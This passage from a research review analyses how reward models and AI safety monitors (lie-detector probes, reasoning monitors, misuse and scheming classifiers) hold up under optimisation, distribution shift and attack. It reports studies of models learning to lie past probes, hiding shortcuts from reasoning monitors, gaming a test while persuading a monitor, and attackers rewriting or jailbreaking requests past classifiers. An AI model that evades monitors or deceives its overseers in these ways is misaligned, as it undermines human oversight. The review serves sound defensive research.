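If the variances are equal, half the gain is real and half is luck. The real share is never negative, so this kind of noise can shrink the gains in gold score but cannot make that score fall. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because optimisation pushes responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

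A developer can retrain the proxy on fresh responses during the run, which is a mild form of adversarial training. If she splits the run into k equal stages and retrains between them, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts that the final gold score will be higher by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining and that the distances from each stage can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

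### Held-out accuracy as a predictor

If a reward model's errors were pure noise, its accuracy on held-out pairs would be enough to predict how it fares under optimisation. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out the relationship under the same assumptions as before. It simplifies to

real share of the gain = sin²(180° × (a − ½)),

where a is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. An accuracy of 65% would make 21% of the gain real, 75% would make half of it real, and 90% would make 90% of it real.

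Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. More accurate proxies generally produced better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies with similar accuracy could behave very differently. With one gold standard, the gold score hardly fell however far the optimisation went, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy, a pattern that noise alone cannot produce.

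The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted best on pairs with a preferred response ranked near the top and a rejected one from the middle. Wen and colleagues suggest that training pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, so the proxy's mistakes among those matter most. Rewording the test prompts made accuracy a weaker predictor for reinforcement learning, while ranking five responses per prompt instead of two made it a slightly better one. Using test responses written by the policy made no consistent difference.

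Gao and colleagues expected two proxies with the same loss on held-out data (a measure of how badly they predict preferences) to resist optimisation equally well, whatever their size and the amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found a counterexample when they repeated the experiment with open models. They trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed. Some of these overoptimised, but the one with the highest held-out loss did not.

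The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues compared proxies that varied widely in quality, some barely better than guessing, whereas the five proxies in the later study differed only slightly in quality. Held-out loss may therefore distinguish poor reward models from good ones but not rank the good ones. Taori and colleagues had the same problem with image classifiers, where overall accuracy accounted for much of the apparent robustness.

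Coste and colleagues also used the fact that their equally good proxies had different weaknesses. They gave each response the lowest of the five proxies' scores, or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. With either rule, best-of-n sampling showed no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500. Reinforcement learning also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original policy to avoid overoptimisation. When they used a plain average, disagreement among the proxies nearly tripled during training, which suggests that the policy was moving towards responses that only some of them overrated. A developer with several monitors could act on their highest suspicion score, though this would also raise the false-positive rate.

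### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have compared reward models' scores on standard benchmarks with the results of optimising against those models. The largest, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt, and 17 reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model as the ground truth. The table shows how well accuracy predicted the results.

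| Study | Reward models | Correlation, best-of-n | Correlation, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 and 17 | 0.87 | no figure; gains level off |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | apparently 6 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | not tested | below 0.4, sometimes negative |

All of these are rank correlations except 0.87, which is an ordinary correlation. The figures for *Personalized RewardBench* are weak evidence. Its published rank correlations are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that it ranked only six reward models. With six models, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily arise by chance.

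The correlation of 0.87 is impressive, but choosing among 16 responses applies little optimisation pressure. It corresponds to d = 1.35, where even the weaker reward model in the invented example had only just passed its peak. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, which suggests that accuracy stops mattering once it is good enough. However, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run, chosen across several settings. This measures peak performance and leaves out any later decline, so two reward models could look equally good even if one would have ruined the policy after a few hundred more steps.

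Some of their most accurate reward models also produced poor policies when they came from a different model family than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how a family of reasoning models was trained, similarly reports that higher benchmark scores did not always lead to better results and that vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score by writing longer answers, while response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

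Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give a clear example of two reward models that look the same on held-out data. The models are Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, and RRM-32B, a specialised reward model. Both are language models that explain their reasoning before choosing the better response, so they work much like prompted monitors. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each.

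| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons (HelpSteer3) | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Policy trained against it | kept improving | collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the second policy got much worse at science, coding and following instructions. Lai and colleagues attribute this to verdicts that were right for the wrong reasons. For example, a reward model might correctly prefer a kind reply to a cold one, but cite the kind reply's bullet points as its reason. It would pass the test case but then reward bullet points during training.

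This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one pair of reward models that also differ in size and training. A language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote most of the reference explanations and also judged whether the reasons matched them. Still, a further experiment supports the concern. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training it to give sound reasons as well raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29.2%. Policies trained against reward models of this second kind also performed better. A developer could check a prompted monitor's explanations in the same way, but not a probe's, because a probe gives only a score.

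Accuracy also predicts so poorly because only some of a reward model's mistakes harm training. Shang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with one prompt, mistakes on responses that the original policy hardly ever gives have almost no effect on training. The probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially as training continues. Mistakes also do little harm if the reward model scores the response below the policy's current average, because training pushes the policy away from that response. Some mistakes help by keeping the policy from settling on a mediocre response when a better one is available.

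In this respect, training is a weaker adversary than a white-box attack on an image, which can find the nearest error directly, however rare it is. But no single accuracy figure can describe how well a reward model will do, because the mistakes that matter depend on the policy. Shang and colleagues tried to correct for this by not counting mistakes that should be harmless. The corrected accuracy usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them never reached 0.4.

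One earlier benchmark did better with reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that its measurements had a correlation of 0.77 with people's preferences among the trained models. It also suggests that a reward model's lower-bound performance may be more informative than its average. This fits the video evidence, where scoring classifiers on their worst frame produced one of the few links between natural robustness and resistance to attacks.

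Together, the studies support using held-out accuracy to rule out bad reward models and to predict the effect of light optimisation. They provide much less support for using it to choose among good reward models for a long training run, which is the choice a developer is more likely to face.

### Lie detectors in the training process

The best evidence that a held-out measurement can predict the result of training comes from lie detectors. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) investigates when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it makes the model lie without getting caught. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. In each one, a user asks an assistant about background facts it has been given, and the assistant either answers truthfully or contradicts those facts. For instance, an executive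 asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app, and the assistant either admits to a fault recorded in its log or denies it.

The researchers assumed that ordinary labellers prefer a lie they don't notice to an unwelcome truth, and that expert labellers can recognise lies but are too expensive to use on every example. A probe trained on 5% of the examples scans the rest, and the experts review whatever it flags. An undetected lie earns a reward of 2, the truth earns 1, and a detected lie earns −1, so the model earns the most by lying whenever the probe will miss the lie.

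Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the resulting preferences and used it to train Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which learns from the dataset's fixed pairs of answers without having the model generate its own. The table gives three of the results.

| Training method | Probe's miss rate | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
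| Reinforcement learning | 5% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 43% | 93% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 18% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, lying rose abruptly once the miss rate passed about 25–30%. The trained models then lied in more than 85% of their answers, and the probe used in training missed nearly all of these lies. With direct preference optimisation, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic miss rates.

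A calculation suggests that reinforcement learning exploited particular weaknesses in the probe. If the miss rate is m, a lie chosen at random earns an average of 2m − (1 − m) = 3m − 1, which exceeds the reward for the truth only when m is greater than two-thirds. The models switched to lying at less than half that miss rate, so they must have learned to produce lies that the probe was especially likely to miss. Under direct preference optimisation, the model could not try out its own answers, and its rate of lying stayed fairly close to the overall rate at which the labellers preferred lies.

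Cundy and Gleave varied the probe's miss rate by moving its threshold, which doesn't change its AUROC, so the AUROC could not have predicted any of this. Letting the probe flag 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1% cut the miss rate from about 32% to 9%. A developer who chose the stricter threshold to save on expert reviews could have ended up with a dishonest model.

The third factor was the penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. When the probe missed about 32% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in roughly 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. The penalty mattered much less when the probe missed only 9% of lies. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty acted only like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty may have helped more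 here because it kept the model close to a starting point that was already fairly honest.

These results show that a measurement on ordinary data can predict the effect of training, at least within one dataset. But Cundy and Gleave tested the probe on the same kind of examples as those used in training, and they expect the tipping point to differ on other datasets. The tipping point may also change as models improve. When they replaced the reward model with one that had learned the true rewards directly, the trained models generally lied more at the same miss rate. They expect larger models to find a detector's weaknesses from fewer examples, and they note that developers of reasoning models increasingly use weak KL penalties. So a 5% miss rate that was safe in this experiment might not be safe for a frontier model.

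The experiment also shows why a lie detector may need to transfer well to be safe to use in training, even if good transfer isn't enough by itself. If a probe misses 5% of lies in its test data but 43% of those that arise during training, its developer will expect an honest model and may get a deceptive one. Natural shifts often raise miss rates by this much or more.

Most of the lies from the model trained with a 43% miss rate scored below the probe's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for evasion. They also recommend a miss rate below 10%, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model, and training methods that limit exploration.

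### Whether internal features resist training

In this experiment, the probe always read the original model's activations as that model processed the answer. The trained model could lower its score only by changing what it wrote, because changes to its own activations didn't affect the score. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model can learn to hide deception from a probe that reads its current activations.

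FAR.AI's Deception Team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that hiding deception from a white-box monitor is harder than hiding it from a monitor that reads text. A model can learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But a model that lies only when it expects to get away with it, and keeps its story consistent, probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is concealing it. Learning new representations to replace these would be difficult late in training, and suppressing the existing ones would have significant drawbacks.

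The team say their own experiments support this. When they trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, they found surprisingly little optimisation against probes. They also built a model to show how vulnerable a monitor that reads text can be. The model wrote code that worked only for the one test it had seen and added an argument defending the code. A weaker model acting as the monitor accepted the code, even though its instructions warned about this kind of cheating.

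Other evidence complicates the claim that internal features are hard to change. Probes lost accuracy on the models that Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned to lie, and chat training weakened probes for sycophantic lies in the study by Ying and colleagues. These results show that a probe can lose its signal even when training puts no pressure on the model to hide it. They don't contradict the finding about reinforcement learning, because the training was different.

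The argument is weakest when the probe's score is part of the training objective. *The Promise of White-Box Tools* acknowledges that activations can change readily under direct optimisation, and limits its claim to typical reinforcement learning. Direct optimisation can move activations across a linear probe's boundary by the shortest path, and the model's other abilities limit this only if those abilities depend on the features the probe reads. They may not, since Ying and colleagues' steering results suggest that a general truth direction can accompany truthful answers without helping to produce them.

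If the argument is right, it would support the claim that monitors which transfer better also tend to resist optimisation better. A probe that reads a representation the model needs for deception should work across many kinds of deception, and removing that representation through training should harm the model's abilities. A probe that reads an incidental feature of the training data should transfer badly, and training could remove that feature with little harm. To test this, researchers could suppress the features that different probes read and check whether the model's abilities suffer most for the probes that transfer best.

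Light optimisation against a probe may be safer than full training. Cundy and Gleave cite a study by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy by combining a sycophancy probe's score with a reward model and using the result for best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among responses that the model already gives, so it cannot alter the features that the probe reads. It can still select responses that the probe scores wrongly, and is more likely to do so as n grows.

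### Penalties on written reasoning

Cundy and Gleave summarise an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and penalised plans to cheat on the task. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

The same kind of pressure could arise by accident. Suppose a developer means to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but mistakenly applies the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid part of the penalty by taking shortcuts without mentioning them. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would report fewer shortcuts while becoming worse at detecting those that remained.

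Testing the monitor on new tasks before this training would not reveal the problem, because the model would not yet have changed. The loss may be smaller when a model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. FAR.AI's team point to recent work in which models struggled to hide their reasoning on difficult problems, so a monitor of written reasoning might keep working on such problems even when models are trained against it. But a shortcut usually takes less reasoning than an honest solution, so that reasoning is easier to leave out.

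## Misuse and sabotage monitors tested on shifted data and on attacks

Few studies have tested monitors on both shifted data and attacks, so image classifiers and reward models have had to serve as proxies. In the most useful comparison, Kramár and colleagues at Google measured how often 16 classifiers missed harmful requests in several kinds of shifted data and harmful requests that an attacker had rewritten.

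### Google's classifiers for cyberattack requests

The classifiers read the prompts that users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because such requests closely resemble requests for help with ordinary security work, such as reviewing code for vulnerabilities. Three of the classifiers are prompted Gemini models. The other 13 are probes that read activations from a layer halfway through the model, and only one of these probes had long inputs in its training data.

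| Harmful test set | What it contains | Similar examples in training |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Requests that security experts collected and labelled | 1,928 |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that become malicious over several turns | 41 |
| Long inputs | Harmful requests placed among very large amounts of code | None, except for one probe |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks altered by publicly known methods | None |
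| Rewritten attacks | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote to get past a monitor | None |

The harmless test sets include ordinary prompts, security questions that only look like attacks, and coding requests padded with so much code that they average more than 900,000 tokens.

For each probe, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates:

weighted error = (Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ)

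The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on security questions. But the validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the rule minimises (50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55. A threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 10% has a weighted error of 1.36%. Lowering the threshold to cut the miss rate to 6% would increase the weighted error to 1.45% if the false-positive rate rose to 1%.

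This rule never checks the threshold on long inputs. One probe caught every harmful request in a long input, but it also flagged 82.1% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.1% of short ordinary ones, so it would be useless in practice.

### Two remedies for long inputs

An attention probe gives each token a weight that depends on its activations, then takes the weighted average of the tokens' scores. In an input of a million tokens, this average can dilute a short harmful request so much that the probe fails to detect it. To counter this, Kramár and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on long inputs, which made training 22 times as expensive. They also designed a probe that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, and they chose this probe for further experiments.

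| | Attention probe | Attention probe trained on long inputs | Windowed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Long harmless inputs flagged | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Attacks in long inputs missed | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% |

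Training on long inputs and using a windowed probe both nearly eliminated misses on long inputs. But out of 431 rewritten attacks, the attention probe missed 187, the one trained on long inputs missed 153, and the windowed probe missed 183. The drop from 187 to 153 may overstate the benefit of the extra training, because that probe also flagged twice as many ordinary prompts.

This is the most direct evidence from monitors on the intervention claim, that a change which improves transfer also improves resistance, and it counts against the claim for these changes. The original probe failed on long inputs because other text diluted the harmful request. Rewriting changes the request itself, so there is no particular reason to expect a fix for dilution to help.

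Kramár and colleagues also repeated the evaluation with a weight of 1 for misses instead of 5, which produced stricter thresholds. The windowed probe then missed 10.0% of attacks in long inputs, compared with 92.2% for the attention probe. But it missed more of the rewritten attacks than the attention probe did (69.6% compared with 47.6%), even though it flagged more ordinary prompts.

One probe seemed to improve on both tests, but its advantage depended on the threshold. Its design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and builds on the best ones. With the original weights, the probe missed 4.8% of attacks in long inputs and 27.6% of rewritten attacks, and flagged only 0.1% of ordinary prompts. At the stricter threshold, it missed 60.1% of rewritten attacks, more than the attention probe did.

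Kramár and colleagues conclude that "our techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They still put probes into production, partly because combining a probe with a prompted Gemini model produced fewer errors than using either alone, while running Gemini on only about 8% of prompts. The error bars on that comparison are wide.

### Whether the best at transfer are the best at resistance

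The same results allow a rough test of the ranking claim, that monitors which transfer better also tend to resist adversaries better. Kramár and colleagues do not report rank correlations, but the table below gives correlations calculated from their published miss rates. Each correlation compares the classifiers' ranking by misses on one test set with their ranking by misses on rewritten attacks. The last column covers the ten classifiers with the lowest test error, meaning the weighted average of a classifier's error rates across the test sets.

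| Test set compared with rewritten attacks | All 16 classifiers | Best ten |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn attacks | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Long inputs | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Known jailbreaks | 0.22 | −0.47 |
| Short attacks | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Some of the 0.75 correlation comes from probes that flag far too much, so it supports the ranking claim less well than it appears to. One probe had the lowest miss rates on both multi-turn attacks (2.7%) and rewritten attacks (3.9%), but it also flagged 44.0% of long harmless inputs and 70.5% of harmless conversations about security. The probe with the second-lowest miss rate on both sets flagged 75.4% of those conversations. A monitor that flags nearly everything will miss few harmful cases in any set, so differences in how readily monitors flag will look like differences in general robustness. Without these two probes, the correlation falls to 0.63.

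Limiting the comparison to the best ten classifiers removes those that flag the most harmless inputs. Each of the ten flags less than 1% of short ordinary prompts and less than 2% of long harmless inputs. With ten classifiers, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and none does. The ten also vary less in quality than the full set, which tends to lower any correlation.

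The negative correlation for known jailbreaks deserves particular caution, because selecting the ten best classifiers by test error can itself create one. Test error includes misses on both known jailbreaks and rewritten attacks, so a classifier that does badly on one set is more likely to make the best ten if it does well on the other. Two probes designed by AlphaEvolve missed relatively few rewritten attacks, about 28% each, but missed 11.3% and 42.3% of known jailbreaks. Several attention probes missed only 2–4% of known jailbreaks but more than 42% of rewritten attacks.

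At the stricter thresholds, for which Kramár and colleagues list 15 classifiers, the correlations are 0.80 for multi-turn attacks, 0.24 for long inputs and 0.48 for known jailbreaks. For the best ten classifiers, they are 0.77, 0.33 and 0.13. The earlier negative correlation disappears, and the one for multi-turn attacks gets stronger. Multi-turn attacks may be the most informative set because, like rewritten attacks, they require a monitor to recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar wording. Long inputs mostly test whether the monitor can find a request it would otherwise recognise.

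In this set of classifiers, misses on short attacks, which most resemble the training data, predicted misses on rewritten attacks better than misses on long inputs or known jailbreaks did. Two of the three transfer tests were therefore less useful than an ordinary test the developer would have run anyway. Studies of effective robustness in image classifiers make a similar comparison when they measure how far accuracy on shifted data exceeds what ordinary accuracy would predict.

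The 16 classifiers are also less varied than you might expect from their number, because the probes all read the same layer of the same model and several differ only in how they combine scores across tokens. Chance also affects how the probes rank. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each probe from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. When they simulated repeating this process, the windowed probe beat the later AlphaEvolve probe 51% of the time.

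### One rewrite per request

The attacks in this comparison were weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once, and every classifier was tested on the same rewrites. Under the definitions used for average and worst-case error, these rewrites are close to another fixed data distribution. The only search was for better instructions for the attacking model. AlphaEvolve's changes to those instructions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

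The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it passed the monitor and Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the answer that a version without safety training gave to the original request. This prevented an attacker from succeeding by rewriting a harmful request as an innocent one. Some early attacks crashed the server, and the evaluation counted the missing responses as successes until the researchers corrected the scoring.

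The attacker had up to ten attempts at each of 100 requests, with feedback on whether the previous attempts had passed the monitor and produced a harmful answer. This was run 20 times per request and compared with repeating the first attempt.

For example, if 4 of the 20 first attempts at a request succeed, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 89% of the time. On average, the attacker with feedback did no better than independent repetition, so it wasn't learning anything useful about the monitor. Showing it successful and failed attacks from other runs helped only slightly. A persistent user could still evade the monitor far more often than the 43% miss rate for one rewrite suggests.

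A stronger attacker might also change how the classifiers rank, as happened when image researchers replaced two common attacks with AutoAttack. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Davies, 2026) reports that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8% depending on how much the attacker had been optimised with reinforcement learning, even though the attackers had trained only against other monitors.

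### Anthropic's classifiers against paid attackers

People who spend days looking for weaknesses are much stronger adversaries than a model that rewrites each request once. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested four versions of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in a bounty programme looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets the model to answer many different dangerous questions.

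The participants had eight target questions. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The table shows what the participants found and how often each system refused requests in production traffic.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
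|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| A cheaper classifier that screens exchanges for a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Production system, in which a probe does the screening | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

Participants attacked the production system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No strategy got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. The system also refused fewer legitimate requests than the oldest system, so its resistance to attack does not come from flagging more requests of every kind.

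A single vulnerability is too few to show that the production system is the most resistant. If it were as weak as the oldest system, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. At the rate for the cheaper two-stage system, that chance would be about 48%. These calculations treat the attempts as independent and equally skilled, which they were not. The researchers also changed the questions and the payment scheme partway through the series of tests.

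Who attacks a system matters at least as much as how many attempts they make. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues note that expert attackers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The results for the production system come from the same kind of bounty programme, so they cannot rule out that such experts would find universal jailbreaks for it too.

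The researchers also tested individual classifiers on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. To test transfer to other attackers, they used only exchanges from people whose attacks did not appear in the training data. A linear probe reading every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that read fewer layers missed more. The probe that read every layer performed almost as well as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier, which takes much more compute.

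Combining the probe and the fine-tuned classifier worked better than either alone. Their scores had a lower rank correlation than the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers, which suggests that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues had relied on similar variation when they combined reward models. The production system uses this combination for the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe flags as suspicious.

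This system's history mildly supports the intervention claim. Anthropic chose a design partly because it did well on fixed attacks from unfamiliar people, and the resulting system did at least as well against live attackers as its predecessors had. But the fixed attacks came from people trying to beat a classifier, so they resemble live attacks much more than a new dataset or a longer prompt does. The researchers did not run all four systems on the fixed set, so we can't tell whether those results would have predicted how the systems ranked against live attackers.

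Anthropic's result of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and Google's miss rates of 20% or more on a single rewrite measure different things. Google counted each successful request separately, while Anthropic required one strategy to work on most of eight questions. Anthropic's classifiers also read the model's response, which may reveal harm that the prompt disguises, while Google's read only the prompt. Requests about cyberattacks closely resemble legitimate work, so a cyber monitor strict enough to catch most attacks would also block many security professionals.

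Attacks that get past a monitor can also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks that had worked on the oldest system to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. This loss of ability protects the public even when the monitor fails, but the gap between the two results suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy much less.

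### One monitor for two kinds of misuse

The classifiers at Google and Anthropic each cover one subject. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests whether a monitor for AI agents can handle two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, the malicious instruction comes from a source other than the user, such as an email the agent reads. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts covering both.

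The monitors in the next table all use the same language model, Gemma 4 26B, with different instructions and different parts of the transcript.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC, decomposition | AUROC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| The current message; judges the agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| The whole conversation; judges the combined intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The whole conversation; judges the agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
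| Quotations that another step extracts from the conversation | 0.953 | 0.990 |

The monitor that judges overall intent is the best of the four on decomposition attacks but performs close to chance on prompt injections. The benchmark's harmless injection transcripts also contain a malicious instruction, which the agent ignores, so a monitor that reacts to the presence of malicious text cannot distinguish an agent that obeys from one that doesn't. On these transcripts, no threshold brought the intent monitor's false-positive rate below 63%.

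Having the monitor judge the agent's action instead raised its AUROC on injections from 0.521 to 0.985 and lowered its AUROC on decomposition attacks by only 0.008. A change like this may also help against adversaries, because an attacker can reword a malicious instruction freely, but the agent must eventually take some harmful action for the attack to achieve anything. The attacker can't simply remove that action, though they may be able to make it look more innocent to the monitor.

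However, alarming content can still trigger these monitors when the agent does no harm. Pramod and colleagues created versions of the decomposition transcripts in which the agent refuses at the point where it would have begun to do harm. With most of the underlying models, the monitors that judge actions flagged 28–48% of these refusals, at thresholds meant to keep false positives on ordinary harmless transcripts below 10%.

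Pramod and colleagues say that good performance on their benchmark is not evidence of robustness to an intentional adversary. They also point out that a single Gemma model wrote all the completions and simulated all the tools. A monitor that does well on both kinds of misuse may have adapted partly to that model's way of writing. They did run the main designs on several other models to check that the results did not depend on Gemma also being the monitor.

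### Training a monitor against an attacker

Developers can also start by making a monitor more resistant to attack, then test whether it transfers better. Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026) did this in *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade* with a monitor for scheming, in which an AI agent secretly works towards goals its user would not accept. The monitor reads a transcript, including the agent's tool use, and scores it from 0 (harmless) to 10 (egregious scheming).

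They first trained an attacker, based on the open model Qwen3-235B, to rewrite flagged transcripts so that the monitor would no longer flag them. They then trained the monitor to detect the concealed scheming it had missed. This is adversarial training, as with image classifiers, except that a language model searches for the attacks and can change the whole transcript.

Merkelbach and Hobbhahn measured the effect with six models from different developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the original Qwen3-235B, none of which had served as an attacker during the monitor's training. Each model rewrote scheming transcripts to evade the monitor while keeping the scheming. The retrained monitor was substantially harder to evade. It was also modestly better at detecting scheming in general, including on data unlike its training data.

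The comparison used only transcripts that both the original and the retrained monitor had flagged before the rewriting, so the retrained monitor gained no advantage simply from recognising more of the original transcripts. Otherwise, the attack success rate would have mixed resistance to rewriting with general accuracy. Effective robustness is meant to solve the same problem for image classifiers. A monitor could still resist rewriting by scoring everything higher, as some of Google's probes in effect did, so its false-positive rate also matters.

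The protection extended to several attackers and new domains even though the monitor had trained against only one attacker. This was not guaranteed, since Zimmerli and colleagues had found that such protection can be narrow in image classifiers. But the six attackers were only prompted, and none had trained against the new monitor as the original attacker had against the old one. Testing the new monitor against an attacker trained against it would show how much of the improvement remains.

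The gain in transfer contrasts with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can make image classifiers rely more on misleading cues. The kind of attack may explain the difference. The attacker in their linear model can change each feature only slightly, whereas an attacker that rewrites text can remove an incidental cue completely. Training against rewritten text should make the monitor rely less on such cues and more on those the attacker can't remove without removing the scheming.

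If this explanation is right, resistance and transfer can improve together because both depend on ignoring incidental cues. The experiment does not show that improving transfer also improves resistance. A developer who improves transfer by collecting more varied transcripts may only reduce the monitor's reliance on cues that differ between datasets, while an attacker looks for the cues it still relies on.

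In *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026), Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, proposes greatly scaling up the method by spending on the order of $10–100 million to build monitors for coding agents. In the full version, hundreds of attackers and hundreds of monitors would train against one another. Apollo hopes this would produce a monitor that is hard for any off-the-shelf attacker to beat.

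The plan needs reliable labels for a huge number of transcripts. Where code can't check whether an agent misbehaved, Apollo Research would use other monitors to label the data. Those monitors would get extra information, such as the strategy used to generate the transcript. Mistakes in their labels could train the new monitor to overlook the same cases.

The plan also assumes that the monitor improves with each round while the AI systems it watches get no chance to adapt. This is reasonable for an agent whose weights are fixed and which never learns whether it was flagged, but not if a developer used the monitor's score in training.

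## What a monitor's test results can and cannot show

Suppose a developer tests her monitor on 300 harmful cases and it flags every one. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of flagging all 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 0.99%, so she can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same bound.

| Harmful cases tested | 95% upper limit on the miss rate after no misses | After one miss |
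|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

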